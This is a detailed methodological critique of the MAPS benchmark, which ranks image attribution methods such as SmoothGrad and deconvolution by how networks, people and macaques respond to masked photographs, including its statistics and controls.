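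Another option is to hide the mask's outline, as Rong and colleagues do by estimating each missing pixel from its neighbours and adding some noise. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that this stops a retrained network from reading the category off the mask, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the same fill to reduce this leak in its evaluation. The method would be less suitable for tests with people, because filling the gaps between scattered pixels produces a blurred version of the entire photograph, which may be much easier to recognise than the pixels alone. Maps with scattered pixels would then gain an unfair advantage.

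### Scattered pixels and compact patches

Attribution methods differ in resolution, and so do the masks made from them. Song and colleagues compared removing scattered pixels from bird photographs with removing a single random rectangle from each. With half of the picture removed, the retrained network's accuracy was 0.71 for scattered pixels and 0.28 for a rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 0.62 for scattered pixels and 0.05 for a rectangle. Neither mask contained any information about the network. Part of the gap arises because a rectangle covering 90% of a photograph almost always hides the bird.

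The same researchers blurred attribution maps before using them to remove the top pixels. Blurring can't add information about the network's decision, because it uses only the map. Yet it lowered the retrained network's accuracy, which counts as a better score on this test, in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. With the neighbour-based fill, blurring still improved the score in 78 of 81. Smoothness alone can therefore raise a method's rank, as it can when methods are ranked by map overlap.

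For EMIs, the direction of the bias is harder to predict. Scattered pixels sample the whole object, and a network trained on such images can evidently use them. A network not trained on them may struggle, because every speck creates an edge against the grey. A person who gets only a glance may also do better with one clear patch showing the muzzle. Smooth maps probably work better when few pixels are kept, but scattered maps could overtake them when more are kept. This could have affected the human comparison in MAPS, since SmoothGrad averages away much of the speckle that other gradient methods leave.

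Researchers can make the masks equally coarse by dividing each photograph into tiles, averaging the scores within each tile and keeping the highest-scoring tiles. With tiles of 16 × 16 pixels, a 224 × 224 photograph has 196 tiles, and a budget of 5% keeps about ten of them. Averaging erases real differences in fine detail, so it would be better to repeat the ranking with at least two tile sizes. Researchers can check how scattered the visible pixels are by measuring the border between visible and grey areas, which is longer when the pixels are spread out. Four separate pixels can have a border of sixteen pixel sides, compared with eight when they form a square.

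Muzellec and colleagues do not describe any such matching between attribution methods. They also blurred the Bubbles maps before choosing the top pixels and faded the edges of the visible areas into the grey, whereas each pixel in an EMI is either fully visible or fully hidden. A difference in human accuracy between EMIs and Bubbles images could come partly from these edges.

### The grey background

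Few images in a training set of ordinary photographs resemble an EMI. Song and colleagues note that a fall in a network's accuracy is therefore ambiguous, because the EMI may lack important pixels or may simply be too unlike the training images. This unfamiliarity lowers network accuracy whatever the quality of the map. It probably affects people less, so it can also make a network and a person appear less alike than they are.

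A grey background also makes some objects harder to see than others. A grey elephant may almost disappear into it, while a red apple stands out. People would then find the masked elephants hard to recognize for a reason unrelated to the map.

Retraining on masked images makes them familiar to the network, but it also changes the network being studied. For vision transformers, *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, 2023) suggests leaving out the hidden patches, because a transformer can process any number of patches. This removes the need to fill the hidden areas, but it doesn't work for ordinary convolutional networks, and people would still have to see something in the gaps. For a benchmark that includes both networks and people, the practical control is to use several fills and check whether the ranking of attribution methods changes.

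Al-Ghetaa ran a small version of this control, replacing the grey with a phase-scrambled background to reduce the influence of the silhouettes left by the masks. Phase scrambling preserves a picture's mix of coarse and fine contrast but destroys its recognisable shapes. Al-Ghetaa used a single scrambled background for all EMIs and repeated the network experiment with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and all ten attribution methods. The error bars became smaller, but the general pattern of results stayed the same for both positive and negative EMIs.

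People never saw these images, because a second human experiment would have cost too much. Al-Ghetaa nevertheless concludes that the human results would have been less noisy with scrambled backgrounds. This is a guess, since the evidence comes from one pair of networks. That evidence is also weak for silhouettes, because people can probably use them more easily than those networks can. Muzellec and colleagues kept the uniform grey in MAPS and report no results with a second fill.

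### Masks made without a network

The simple baselines for map overlap, such as an edge detector or a blob in the middle, can also serve as masks. Researchers would test them like EMIs, with the same budget and grain.

| Control mask | What it keeps | What a high score would suggest | Reported in MAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Randomly chosen tiles | Almost any sample of the photograph is enough | No |
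| Centre-weighted | The area around the middle | The framing of the photograph does much of the work | No |
| Edge detector | Places where brightness changes sharply | Edges are enough, without a network | No |
| Object outline | The whole object, without its background | Finding the object is enough | Yes |

The edge detector is especially important because some attribution maps closely resemble its output. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, a rival method that concentrates its scores on edges was competitive when the top-ranked pixels were removed first. These controls have a precedent, since Song and colleagues included both random and edge-based maps in their tests.

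In MAPS, the researchers drew outline masks by hand. People recognised the resulting cut-outs easily but with low consistency, so a legible mask does not necessarily score well. However, the comparison does not match the number of pixels shown. The objects seem to have covered about 9% of the picture on average. (Muzellec and colleagues give the number of pixels as 90.88% but describe it as very few, so it probably refers to hidden pixels.) A fairer comparison would give each photograph's EMI the same number of pixels as the object in it.

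Larger budgets also distinguish less well between methods because the objects are small. If an object covers 9% of a photograph, an EMI with a budget of 20% can show all of it and plenty of background. Two methods that both find the object may do equally well, even if they rank its parts differently. Their differences are more likely to appear at budgets below 9%, where the EMI can't show the whole object and the ranking determines how much of the muzzle, ears and paws it includes.

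Testing the three missing control masks at two budgets would take only as many trials as testing one attribution method at six budgets. The paired bootstrap could then show whether an attribution method reliably beats the best control.

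## Checking the procedure on networks whose maps are known

Researchers cannot compute the attribution map of a person or a macaque, so they cannot check whether the answers to masked images identified the right map. MAPS therefore tests the procedure first on two networks, a reference and a target. The researchers make EMIs from the reference's maps and record only the target's answers, as they would with an animal. They can then compute the target's maps and check whether the conclusion they drew from its answers was right.

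Suppose both networks recognise dogs by the muzzle. EMIs made from the reference's maps keep the muzzle, so both networks should do well on photographs where it is clear and badly where it is in shadow. If the target relies on the ears instead, the mask often hides them. The target then fails on some photographs that the reference gets right, and the correlation between their accuracies falls. Similar behaviour on the same EMIs should therefore indicate similar maps.

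### Two lists and one correlation

For each attribution method *m*, Muzellec and colleagues compute two quantities. The direct one compares the two networks' maps:

*G*(*m*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1/(‖*Rᵢ* − *Tᵢ*‖ + ε)

Here, *Rᵢ* and *Tᵢ* are the reference's and target's maps of image *i*, ‖*Rᵢ* − *Tᵢ*‖ is the L2 distance between them, and *N* is the number of images. ε is 10⁻⁸ and prevents division by zero when two maps are identical. A larger *G* means the maps are more alike.

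The behavioural quantity uses only the networks' answers:

*P*(*m*) = Spearman correlation, across images, between the reference's and the target's image-level accuracies

Both networks receive the same EMIs, all made from the reference's maps. Calculating *P* doesn't require the target's maps, so the target could also be a person.

The check is the Spearman correlation between *G* and *P* across methods. It is high if the methods that give the two networks similar maps also produce masked images on which the networks succeed and fail together.

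The table below uses invented numbers for four methods at a single pixel budget. Suppose there are only two photographs, and the distances between the networks' maps under method A are 360 and 410. *G* is then the average of 1/360 and 1/410, or 0.0026.

| Method (invented data) | *G* | Rank by *G* | *P* | Rank by *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0026 | 1 | 0.74 | 2 |
| B | 0.0024 | 2 | 0.78 | 1 |
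| C | 0.0021 | 3 | 0.70 | 3 |
| D | 0.0019 | 4 | 0.61 | 4 |

If *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks and *n* is the number of methods, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). Only A and B have changed places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Four of the 24 possible orders of four methods give a correlation of at least 0.8, so a random order would do as well one time in six.

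### Results for the networks

Alghetaa and colleagues found the correlation of about 0.7 in 2024, when they ran this check with ten attribution methods and EMIs from six networks. The six included ordinary convolutional networks, a vision transformer and a network trained without labels. They concluded that the procedure does not depend on the architecture, so they treated the human brain as one more network to compare.

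The 2024 version calculated *G* slightly differently, by averaging the distances and then inverting the average. The two versions can therefore rank methods differently. If one method gives distances of 100 and 900 on two photographs and another gives 400 on both, the second method scores higher in the 2024 version (0.0025 against 0.0020), while the first scores higher in the MAPS version (0.0056 against 0.0025). This is because the MAPS version gives more weight to photographs on which the maps nearly coincide. Real distances probably vary much less than in this example.

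For MAPS, Muzellec and colleagues used twelve methods and paired each target with the network most consistent with it on clean images. For ResNet-50, whose reference was VGG19, the correlation between *G* and *P* was 0.70. They report that behaviour recovered the order of map similarity in most of the networks, which implies that it failed in some.

They also averaged *P* over all the pairs to rank the methods. SmoothGrad came first, with an average correlation of 0.73, and deconvolution came last, with 0.66.

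| Place | Method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SmoothGrad | Gradient averaged over noisy copies |
| 2 | Input times gradient | Gradient |
| 3 | Integrated gradients | Gradient averaged along a path |
| 4 | Input times gradient, smoothed | Averaged over noisy copies |
| 5 | Guided backpropagation | Modified backward signal |
| 6 | GradientSHAP | Gradient averaged over random baselines |
| 7 | Vanilla gradient | Gradient |
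| 8 | Occlusion | Alters the image |
| 9 | Feature permutation | Alters the image |
| 10 | Feature ablation | Removes features |
| 11 | Deconvolution, smoothed | Averaged over noisy copies |
| 12 | Deconvolution | Modified backward signal |

Smoothing moves the vanilla gradient from seventh place to first, but moves input times gradient from second to fourth. The ranking depends only on behaviour, since *G* is not used to compute it. A method ranks high if its EMIs lead two networks to succeed and fail on the same photographs.

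### How the photographs were divided

Muzellec and colleagues randomly split the 160 photographs not reserved for the human experiments into two halves of 80, and repeated this 20 times. They used one half to choose each target's reference and the best and worst methods, and the other half to evaluate those choices. They did this to prevent overfitting, in which a choice looks good only on the photographs used to make it.

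Splitting the photographs into selection and evaluation halves protects less than it seems to, because each reference was chosen by its average over all 20 selection halves. A given photograph has only a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, about one in a million, of never appearing in a selection half, so practically every photograph used for evaluation also influenced the choice. One fixed division of the 160 photographs would have kept selection and evaluation separate. The harm is probably small because there were few options to choose from and the 40 reserved photographs were new.

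### The best of twelve budgets

*P* has a different value at each pixel budget, so there are twelve correlations between *G* and *P* for each target. Muzellec and colleagues report the highest. If the correlation in the invented example were 0.8 at a budget of 5%, 0.4 at 20% and −0.2 at 50%, they would report 0.8.

Taking the maximum raises the result even if *G* and *P* are unrelated. In that case, their correlation over twelve methods would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√11, or 0.30. The highest of twelve independent correlations would average nearly 0.5 and would reach 0.70 about one time in twelve. The correlations at different budgets are not independent, because an EMI at 25% contains every pixel of the EMI at 20%, so the true inflation is smaller. Averaging the maximum over 20 splits does not remove this inflation.

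Muzellec and colleagues are open about this choice, and say the maximum shows that the procedure works for at least one budget. That isn't enough for the intended use, because they find the best budget by looking at the target's maps, which they can't do with a macaque. They could easily have used the splits to choose the budget on one half of the photographs and report the correlation on the other, but they don't describe doing this. Reporting the average over all twelve budgets would also work.

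### Few methods and small differences

Even setting aside the choice of budget, a correlation of 0.70 over twelve methods is imprecise. Its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 0.9, and the interval is wider for the ten methods of 2024. The repeated splits can't narrow the interval, because they vary the photographs but not the methods. Three of the twelve methods are also smoothed versions of others, and GradientSHAP approaches integrated gradients under certain settings, so there are effectively fewer than twelve independent observations.

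The p-value for ResNet-50 is also puzzling. Muzellec and colleagues report 0.04, but a correlation of 0.70 over twelve methods would normally give about 0.01. Averaging the p-values from the different splits might explain the difference.

The first- and last-ranked methods differ by only 0.07, so neighbouring methods differ by about 0.006 on average. With 80 photographs, a single correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval of about 0.61 to 0.82. The comparison is more precise than this interval suggests because it averages over pairs of networks and uses the same photographs for every method, but the data probably cannot separate second place from third.

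Of the twelve methods, Muzellec and colleagues ran a significance test only on the two extremes, SmoothGrad and deconvolution. They measured how well each target's accuracy on the EMIs matched its accuracy on clean images, and SmoothGrad did better (p < 0.001). They plot one point for each combination of target and budget. If the test treated these points as independent, it overstated the evidence, because the same eleven targets and the same photographs recur throughout. The difference may still be real. If SmoothGrad were ahead for all eleven targets, the probability of that by chance would be 1 in 2,048.

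It is also unclear how much of *P* comes from the maps. Two networks will agree to some extent on almost any set of masked images, because some photographs are hard under any mask. Even deconvolution, the worst method, has a *P* of 0.66, and ResNet-50 and VGG19 have a consistency of 0.74 on unmasked images. Calculating *P* for random masks would give a baseline. If random masks scored 0.65, deconvolution's maps would contribute almost nothing, and SmoothGrad's lead over deconvolution would be most of what SmoothGrad's maps contributed.

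### What the distances measure

*G* should reflect whether two networks give high scores to the same parts of a photograph, but the L2 distance also depends on the style of the maps. For example, two methods might produce maps of 100 pixels with scores of 0 or 1. One method marks a single pixel, a different one for each network, so the distance between its two maps is √2, or about 1.4. The other marks 50 pixels for each network, 40 of them the same, so its maps differ at 20 pixels and the distance is √20, or about 4.5. The first method gets the higher *G*, even though its maps have no marked pixel in common.

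Z-scoring the maps solves this. The distances become about 14.2 for the first method and 8.9 for the second, which is the right order. Muzellec and colleagues z-scored the maps when they compared methods with initialisations, but they don't mention doing so for *G*. Without any rescaling, a method with small scores would also appear to give very similar maps. Al-Ghetaa rescaled the maps to run from 0 to 1 when comparing methods, which removes the difference in range but leaves the advantage of sparse maps, as the example with scores of 0 and 1 shows.

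Speckle affects the result even after z-scoring. Smoothing it away raises the correlation between two networks' maps, just as it does between a network's map and a human one. The distance between the two networks therefore falls, even though neither network has changed.

Speckled maps also produce EMIs made of scattered pixels, which networks trained on ordinary photographs may handle erratically. Speckle could therefore lower both *G* and *P*, making them correlate across methods for reasons unrelated to which parts of the image the networks use. Smoothing didn't help input times gradient, which is some evidence that speckle isn't the full explanation, but that comparison depends on a very small difference in *P*. Repeating the check after averaging every map over tiles of the same size would be a better test.

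Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the choice of distance mattered by comparing L2 with L1, which adds up the absolute differences between pixels, and LPIPS, which compares the activations that two pictures produce in a trained network. They used 50 photographs, one network (ConvNeXt) and one method (SmoothGrad). L2 correlated at 0.68 with L1 and at 0.51 with LPIPS, and they describe the resulting rankings as nearly identical.

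If the data are roughly normal, a rank correlation of 0.51 means the two measures put about a third of all pairs in opposite orders. The check depends on whether the twelve methods would keep their order under another distance, and the test can't show this because it covered only one method. Anyone with the maps could find out by recalculating *G* with LPIPS for all twelve.

Al-Ghetaa's thesis gives a reason to expect some change. It tested whether EMIs of the same photograph are more alike than EMIs of different ones. Measures based directly on pixel values did better at large budgets, but LPIPS did better once the EMIs kept less than about 20% of the pixels. As a further control, researchers could compare the reference's map of one photograph with the target's map of another. Any similarity between these maps must come from the method's general style or from tendencies such as scoring the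 centre highly, and they could subtract it from *G*.

### Agreement between networks is not faithfulness

*G*, which Muzellec and colleagues call the ground truth, measures how similar two sets of maps are, but those maps may misrepresent the networks. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* points out that the true explanation of a decision depends on both the model and the data, and is generally unknown for complex models on real tasks.

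Suppose we added an edge detector as a thirteenth method. It doesn't use either network, so it would produce the same map for both. The distance between the maps would be zero on every photograph, giving *G* its highest value. Both networks would receive the same outlines in the EMIs and might well fail on the same photographs, which would make *P* high too. The edge detector would then strengthen the correlation between *G* and *P*, even though its maps contain no information about how either network makes decisions. Some real attribution methods come close to this, because their maps change little when the network's weights are scrambled.

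A ranking by agreement can also penalise a faithful method for correctly showing that the reference and target networks differ. If the reference uses the muzzle and the target uses the ears, their faithful maps will differ. EMIs showing the muzzle will then suit the reference better than the target, so both *G* and *P* will be low.

The order of the twelve methods is therefore best read as a measure of transfer, meaning how far the pixels a method selects for one network have the same effect on another. Muzellec and colleagues themselves call an explanation less transferable if the two networks' maps diverge. They also write that the check establishes which methods "best capture the model's strategy", but this does not follow, because a map can be the same for both networks and faithful to neither. Choosing pairs that behave alike on clean images makes it less likely that the two networks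 use different pixels, but it does not rule out such a map, and neither do the image splits or the alternative distances. Including the edge detector would show how serious the problem is, and would require no human participants.

### From two networks to a network and an animal

Within each check only the method changes, so whatever the two networks really have in common is constant across all twelve methods. The correlation shows that, for a given pair, behaviour can separate methods that give similar maps from methods that give different ones. It can't show whether behaviour would reveal that VGG19 uses more of the same pixels as ResNet-50 than AlexNet does. That comparison is closer to what researchers want when they are looking for the network that sees most like an animal.

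One could test this by keeping the method fixed and correlating *G* with *P* across pairs of networks. Eleven networks give 110 ordered pairs, since swapping the reference and the target changes the EMIs. Muzellec and colleagues computed maps for all eleven networks but do not report this analysis.

Their pairs are also easier than the comparison with humans they are meant to prepare for. ResNet-50 and VGG19 have a consistency of 0.74, compared with 0.53 for ConvNeXt and humans. ResNet-50 and VGG19 both learned from ImageNet, and Rajalingham and colleagues found that networks trained on it differ from human performance in largely the same ways. Alghetaa and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.7 and don't describe selecting well-matched pairs, which is somewhat reassuring. A stronger test would use the 110 pairs to see whether *G* and *P* still correlate when consistency on clean images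 falls to about 0.5.

The check validates *P*, which compares two systems on the same EMIs, but the later human experiments in MAPS compare accuracy on EMIs with human accuracy on clean photographs. The 2024 experiment used *P*, with people in place of one of the networks, so the check supports it more directly than the later ones. The closest evidence from networks for the later design compares only two of the twelve methods, SmoothGrad and deconvolution, on how well accuracy on EMIs matches accuracy on clean images.

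## Ranking the methods on human and macaque behaviour

In the tests on pairs of networks, SmoothGrad ranked first among the twelve methods and deconvolution ranked last. To test whether this order also holds for primates, researchers replace the target network with people or macaques. Their only data are then accuracies on clean and masked photographs.

### The two scores

Muzellec and colleagues use two scores. Both are correlations with primates' image-level accuracy on the clean photographs, but they differ in who sees the masked images:

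- For the primate-tested score, people look at the EMIs, and the researchers correlate their accuracy on the EMIs with accuracy on the clean photographs.
- For the network-tested score, the network that produced the maps classifies its own EMIs, and the researchers correlate its accuracy with the primates' accuracy on the clean photographs.

The 2024 experiment instead correlated the network's accuracy on the EMIs with people's accuracy on the same EMIs. The three comparisons can give different results on the same data, as in this invented example with five photographs:

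| Photograph | People, clean | People, masked | Network, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The mask barely changes which photographs people find hard, so the primate-tested score (a Spearman correlation) is 0.9. The network-tested score is 0.7 because the network performs poorly on photograph 2. The 2024 comparison gives 0.6.

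The primate-tested score measures behavioural validity directly. The network-tested score is much easier to obtain because it needs no new participants, but it can be high even if people can't recognise anything in the masked images. It also needs a baseline, which is the same network's consistency with people on unmasked photographs. If a network scores 0.53 on both clean images and its EMIs, the mask has kept what the network needs, but the network agreed with people just as well before masking. Muzellec and colleagues report ConvNeXt's baseline for 1,280 other photographs, but not for the 40 used in the masking experiments.

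### Ten methods and seven networks in 2024

The earlier human experiment covered far more combinations of method and network than MAPS. Al-Ghetaa describes 50 randomly chosen photographs, masked with ten methods on each of seven networks at a pixel budget of 15%. Participants completed about 35,000 trials. The best combination was SmoothGrad on VGG-16, with a correlation of 0.45, and Alghetaa and colleagues present it as their working hypothesis about which parts of an image people use.

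The result is less certain than the number of trials suggests. Seventy combinations and 50 photographs make 3,500 masked images, so each image received only about ten answers. If people's true accuracy on an image is 0.8, ten answers give a standard error of 0.13. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.45 over 50 photographs is also wide, from about 0.20 to 0.65.

Picking the highest of 70 correlations also inflates the winner's score. If every combination had a true correlation of 0.15 and the errors were independent, the highest of the 70 measured correlations would still average about 0.46. The real inflation was probably smaller, because all combinations used the same photographs and so their errors were not independent. Neither account reports testing whether the winner was reliably ahead of the runner-up. The closest thing to a full ranking on human behaviour is the thesis's charts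 of all ten methods for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but its text names only the winner.

Al-Ghetaa also reports that the best combination came close to the human noise ceiling. The ceiling was the average correlation between two random halves of the human data. It is too low because there is no mention of applying the Spearman-Brown correction. If the halves correlated at 0.50, the reliability of the full data would be 0.67, and a network that always gives the same answers could reach √0.67, or 0.82. A score of 0.45 would then be close to the reported ceiling of 0.50 but well below the true ceiling of 0.82.

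### People looking at masked photographs

For MAPS, Muzellec and colleagues tested people on EMIs made with SmoothGrad on ConvNeXt, using the 40 photographs they had set aside. They compared these EMIs with Bubbles images and with cut-outs of the whole object.

| Masks | Pixels visible | Human accuracy | Consistency with clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object cut-outs | About 9% | 0.93 | 0.38 |
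| Bubbles | Probably 20% | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad EMIs, budget with lowest accuracy | 5% | 0.84 | Not given |
| SmoothGrad EMIs, budget with lowest consistency | 10% | Not given | 0.40 |

The first two percentages are based on the assumption that the preprint's figures count hidden pixels. Muzellec and colleagues state that the percentages for the EMIs refer to visible pixels.

The EMIs are easy to recognise. Accuracy was 0.84 at the 5% budget and at least that high at every other budget. People were also more accurate on EMIs than on Bubbles images at all six budgets in the comparison. The p-value of 0.016 is the smallest that a one-sided Wilcoxon test can give with six pairs (1/2⁶). Some of this advantage could come from how the researchers made the masks, since the Bubbles images had faded edges and a nominal 5% budget may reveal more than 5% of an EMI's pixels.

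The evidence on consistency, which determines the ranking, is weaker. Muzellec and colleagues write that EMIs outperformed Bubbles on this measure too, but their test gives t(5) = 1.746 and a one-sided p of 0.07. EMI consistency is lowest at the 10% budget rather than the smallest one, which suggests that these values fluctuate a lot. With 40 photographs, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.40 runs from about 0.10 to 0.63.

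The cut-outs, which Muzellec and colleagues use as their example of a bad explanation, show about as many pixels as an EMI with a 10% budget. The cut-outs had a consistency of 0.38 and the EMIs 0.40, so the two are practically indistinguishable at that budget. Any advantage of SmoothGrad over showing the object must come from other budgets, for which there are no comparable cut-outs.

How much the high accuracy on the cut-outs lowered their consistency depends on how much accuracy varied between photographs. The preprint gives the cut-outs' accuracy as 0.93 ± 0.09 and calls the 0.09 a standard error, but 40 accuracies between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.93 can't have a standard error above about 0.04. The 0.09 and the 0.12 given for Bubbles are probably standard deviations across photographs. If so, accuracy varied about three quarters as much across the cut-outs as across the Bubbles images.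 The smaller variation may explain part of the cut-outs' lower consistency, but probably not all of it, since the reliability of every dataset exceeded 0.8.

Muzellec and colleagues also showed people EMIs made with deconvolution. As the budget shrank, accuracy and consistency fell faster than with SmoothGrad. This is the most direct evidence that one attribution method is better than another at picking out what people use, but it appears only as two curves in the supplement, without a significance test.

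Muzellec and colleagues report a total of 8,640 trials for the whole EMI experiment, but testing two methods with 36 answers per image would take 17,280. Either the total covers only one method, or each image received about half the stated number of answers.

### The network in place of participants

Muzellec and colleagues next asked whether ConvNeXt's answers to its own EMIs could replace human answers. They report two comparisons of the network-tested score.

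In the first, SmoothGrad on ConvNeXt predicted human accuracy on clean photographs about as well as human performance on Bubbles images did (t(5) = 0.432, p = 0.684). The researchers describe this as achieving Bubbles-level consistency. But failing to find a difference does not establish that two methods are equivalent, especially with six data points. The t-value implies a 95% interval from about −5 to 7 times the observed difference. If the average difference was 0.02, the interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.14. To claim equivalence, the researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, say 0.05, and show that the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

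The second comparison is between SmoothGrad and deconvolution, and its published statistics are inconsistent. Muzellec and colleagues report t(5) = 1.888 and p = 0.009. With five degrees of freedom, that t-value gives a one-sided p of 0.059 and a two-sided p of 0.118. A one-sided p of 0.009 would require a t of about 3.46. A misprint in the p-value seems most likely, since 0.059 and 0.009 differ by a single digit, but the t-value could also be wrong. If the t-value is right, the difference between the best and worst methods falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

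All these tests count each pixel budget as a separate observation, which can make a difference look too certain. Suppose SmoothGrad led deconvolution by 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 at the six budgets. The average lead is 0.11 and t is about 30, which looks conclusive. But with only 40 photographs, the uncertainty in such a difference is around ±0.18, so a different set of 40 photographs could reverse it. The tests can also make a real difference look less certain than it is. If SmoothGrad is far ahead at the 5% budget but level with deconvolution at 50%, as expected when large masks reveal most of the object, the variation between budgets lowers t even though the advantage is real.

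A better test would be a paired bootstrap over the 40 photographs, applied to the average score across budgets. It would give a usable confidence interval without any new trials.

### What the methods cost in trials

The main practical argument for MAPS is that it needs much less human data than Bubbles.

| Purpose | Human trials on 40 photographs |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean photographs | About 4,300 |
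| Making the Bubbles maps | About 36,000 |
| Testing the Bubbles images at seven budgets | 9,960 |
| Testing the cut-outs | About 1,440 |
| Testing the EMIs at six budgets | 8,640 reported |
| Running the network on its own EMIs | 0 |

The figures for clean photographs and cut-outs are the number of photographs multiplied by the minimum number of answers per photograph. A Bubbles map requires 900 answers per photograph, while a network's map requires none.

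Muzellec and colleagues conclude that MAPS can eliminate the Bubbles trials and shift human testing from discovery to "lightweight validation". This overlooks the human data needed to choose the network. They selected ConvNeXt using human accuracy on 1,280 photographs, and even 36 answers per photograph would make 46,080 trials, more than the Bubbles maps required. A laboratory can reuse such data for many experiments, but a new kind of task would need a new set. The network-tested score also depends on having a network that resembles people, which Bubbles does not require.

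### Macaques

Muzellec and colleagues then applied the network-tested score to the two macaques. They pooled the animals' accuracies on the 40 clean photographs and correlated them with a network's accuracies on its own EMIs. SmoothGrad did better than deconvolution (t(5) = 2.79, one-sided p = 0.019).

This time the t-value and p-value are consistent. A one-sided test is reasonable because the earlier tests on networks had already indicated which method would do better. The two-sided p of 0.038 would also be below 0.05. The test still has the weakness of treating six budgets as six observations.

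The macaques never saw the masked images in this comparison. The result therefore measures how well a network predicts macaque behaviour from part of a photograph, and doesn't show that macaques could recognise the object from the same part. Muzellec and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their maps capture visual strategies shared by humans and macaques. A direct test would require showing the EMIs to macaques.

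They support this conclusion by noting that SmoothGrad's score approached 0.79, the correlation between humans and macaques on the clean photographs, but they don't give the score. The comparison would also be more informative if they reported the network's score on unmasked photographs. If the network predicted macaque accuracy as well from whole photographs as from EMIs, a high score on EMIs would show that the masks did little damage, but not that they isolated the features macaques use.

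The caption for this comparison names ConvNeXt, but the network was probably the self-supervised ResNet-50, as in the main text and two other captions in the same figure. The researchers seem to have adapted the captions from the human experiment, because one of them mentions "human recognition patterns" when the correlation is with macaques. The researchers also call the ResNet-50 "accuracy-matched", which suggests they considered its overall accuracy as well as its consistency when they chose it.

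### Predicting activity in IT cortex

The implants in the macaques' IT cortex were arrays of 96 electrodes, three to a hemisphere. While the animals looked at the clean photographs, the electrodes picked up spikes from small groups of neurons. The researchers averaged the responses from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each photograph appeared. The methods section then describes the following analysis:

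1. Give the masked versions of the photographs to the self-supervised ResNet-50, and record the activity of its units in one layer. Earlier tests on Brain-Score had identified this layer as the best match to IT cortex.
2. For each recording site, fit a weighted sum of the units' activities that predicts how strongly the site responded to the clean version of each photograph.
3. Compare the predictions with the actual responses, correct for noise and average over all sites.

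The second step uses ridge regression. If *yᵢ* is the site's response to clean photograph *i*, and *xᵢ* is the list of unit activities for the masked version, ridge regression chooses the weights *w* that minimise

Σᵢ (*yᵢ* − *w* · *xᵢ*)² + λ‖*w*‖²

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a regression with thousands of units and a few hundred photographs could fit the noise perfectly and predict new responses badly.

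The third step gives the percentage of explained variance,

100 × *r*²/√(*a* × *b*)

where *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, and *a* and *b* are the reliabilities of the two. A full correction of *r*² would divide by *a* × *b* without the square root, so this version underestimates the true value. It does so for both attribution methods, so it probably has little effect on the comparison between them.

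SmoothGrad masks predicted the neural responses better than deconvolution masks did (t(5) = 2.91, one-sided p = 0.017). Muzellec and colleagues report that the SmoothGrad masks kept most of the predictive power the network had with whole photographs.

The main text describes a different analysis, in which the researchers trained decoders to identify the object from the neural responses, then correlated the decoders' performance with the network's behaviour on EMIs. This would test whether the same photographs are hard for the network and for a decoder trained on IT activity. The regression instead tests how well the network's internal activity predicts the neural responses. The published result probably comes from the regression, because the figure caption matches it.

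As with behaviour, the neural data come only from clean photographs. If one mask shows most of an elephant and another shows scattered bits of grass, the network's activity for the first will probably better predict the brain's response to the whole elephant. This would happen even if the neurons relied on different parts of the elephant from those the map ranked highest. Random masks and object cut-outs would show how much of the advantage comes from leaving the object visible. Muzellec and colleagues report neither control for the neural analysis.

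They also write in their discussion that the method that best predicts behaviour "maximizes" the prediction of IT responses. But they tested only two methods on the neural data, which can show that SmoothGrad beats deconvolution but not that it beats the other ten.

### When the winner depends on the photograph

Every photograph in MAPS shows one of ten kinds of object. An experiment at TU Dresden suggests that a different selection of photographs could change the ranking. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues used 60 photographs of three kinds: objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). They compared Grad-CAM and XRAI on a ResNet-152. XRAI divides the photograph into regions and scores each region with integrated gradients.

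Each masked photograph showed only the top 5% of pixels. Participants saw a category name, then a masked photograph, and said whether the two matched. In the first experiment, a wrong name could be any of the other five categories, so people could often reject it from the colours alone. In the second, with 24 new participants, a wrong name always came from the same kind of photograph, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The table gives the results of this harder version and the share of masked photographs for which the network placed the right category among its top five out of 365.

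| Kind of photograph | Human errors, Grad-CAM | Human errors, XRAI | Network's top five, Grad-CAM | Network's top five, XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 15.0% | 7.5% | 30% | 50% |
| Indoor scenes | 6.0% | 16.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Landscapes | 15.0% | 19.4% | 15% | 0% |

People made twice as many errors with Grad-CAM as with XRAI on objects, but fewer than half as many on indoor scenes, and both differences were significant. Grad-CAM had a significant advantage for landscapes in the first experiment but not in the second. Müller and colleagues noticed that Grad-CAM often showed the base of a lighthouse and hid the more distinctive top. XRAI tended to select areas with clear edges, such as a chair seat or a dark computer screen, which do little to identify the room. Grad-CAM more often selected the dishes on a dining table.

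Averaged over all the photographs, the error rates of Grad-CAM (12.0%) and XRAI (14.4%) did not differ significantly. Reporting only the average would hide two large differences in opposite directions. Given the error rates for objects and indoor scenes, XRAI would lead on a set containing only these two kinds of photograph if more than about 58% showed objects, and Grad-CAM would lead otherwise. The experiment measured average accuracy, not consistency, and had only two categories of each kind. Even so, its results make it risky to assume that SmoothGrad's lead on apples and zebras would carry over to kitchens and coastlines.

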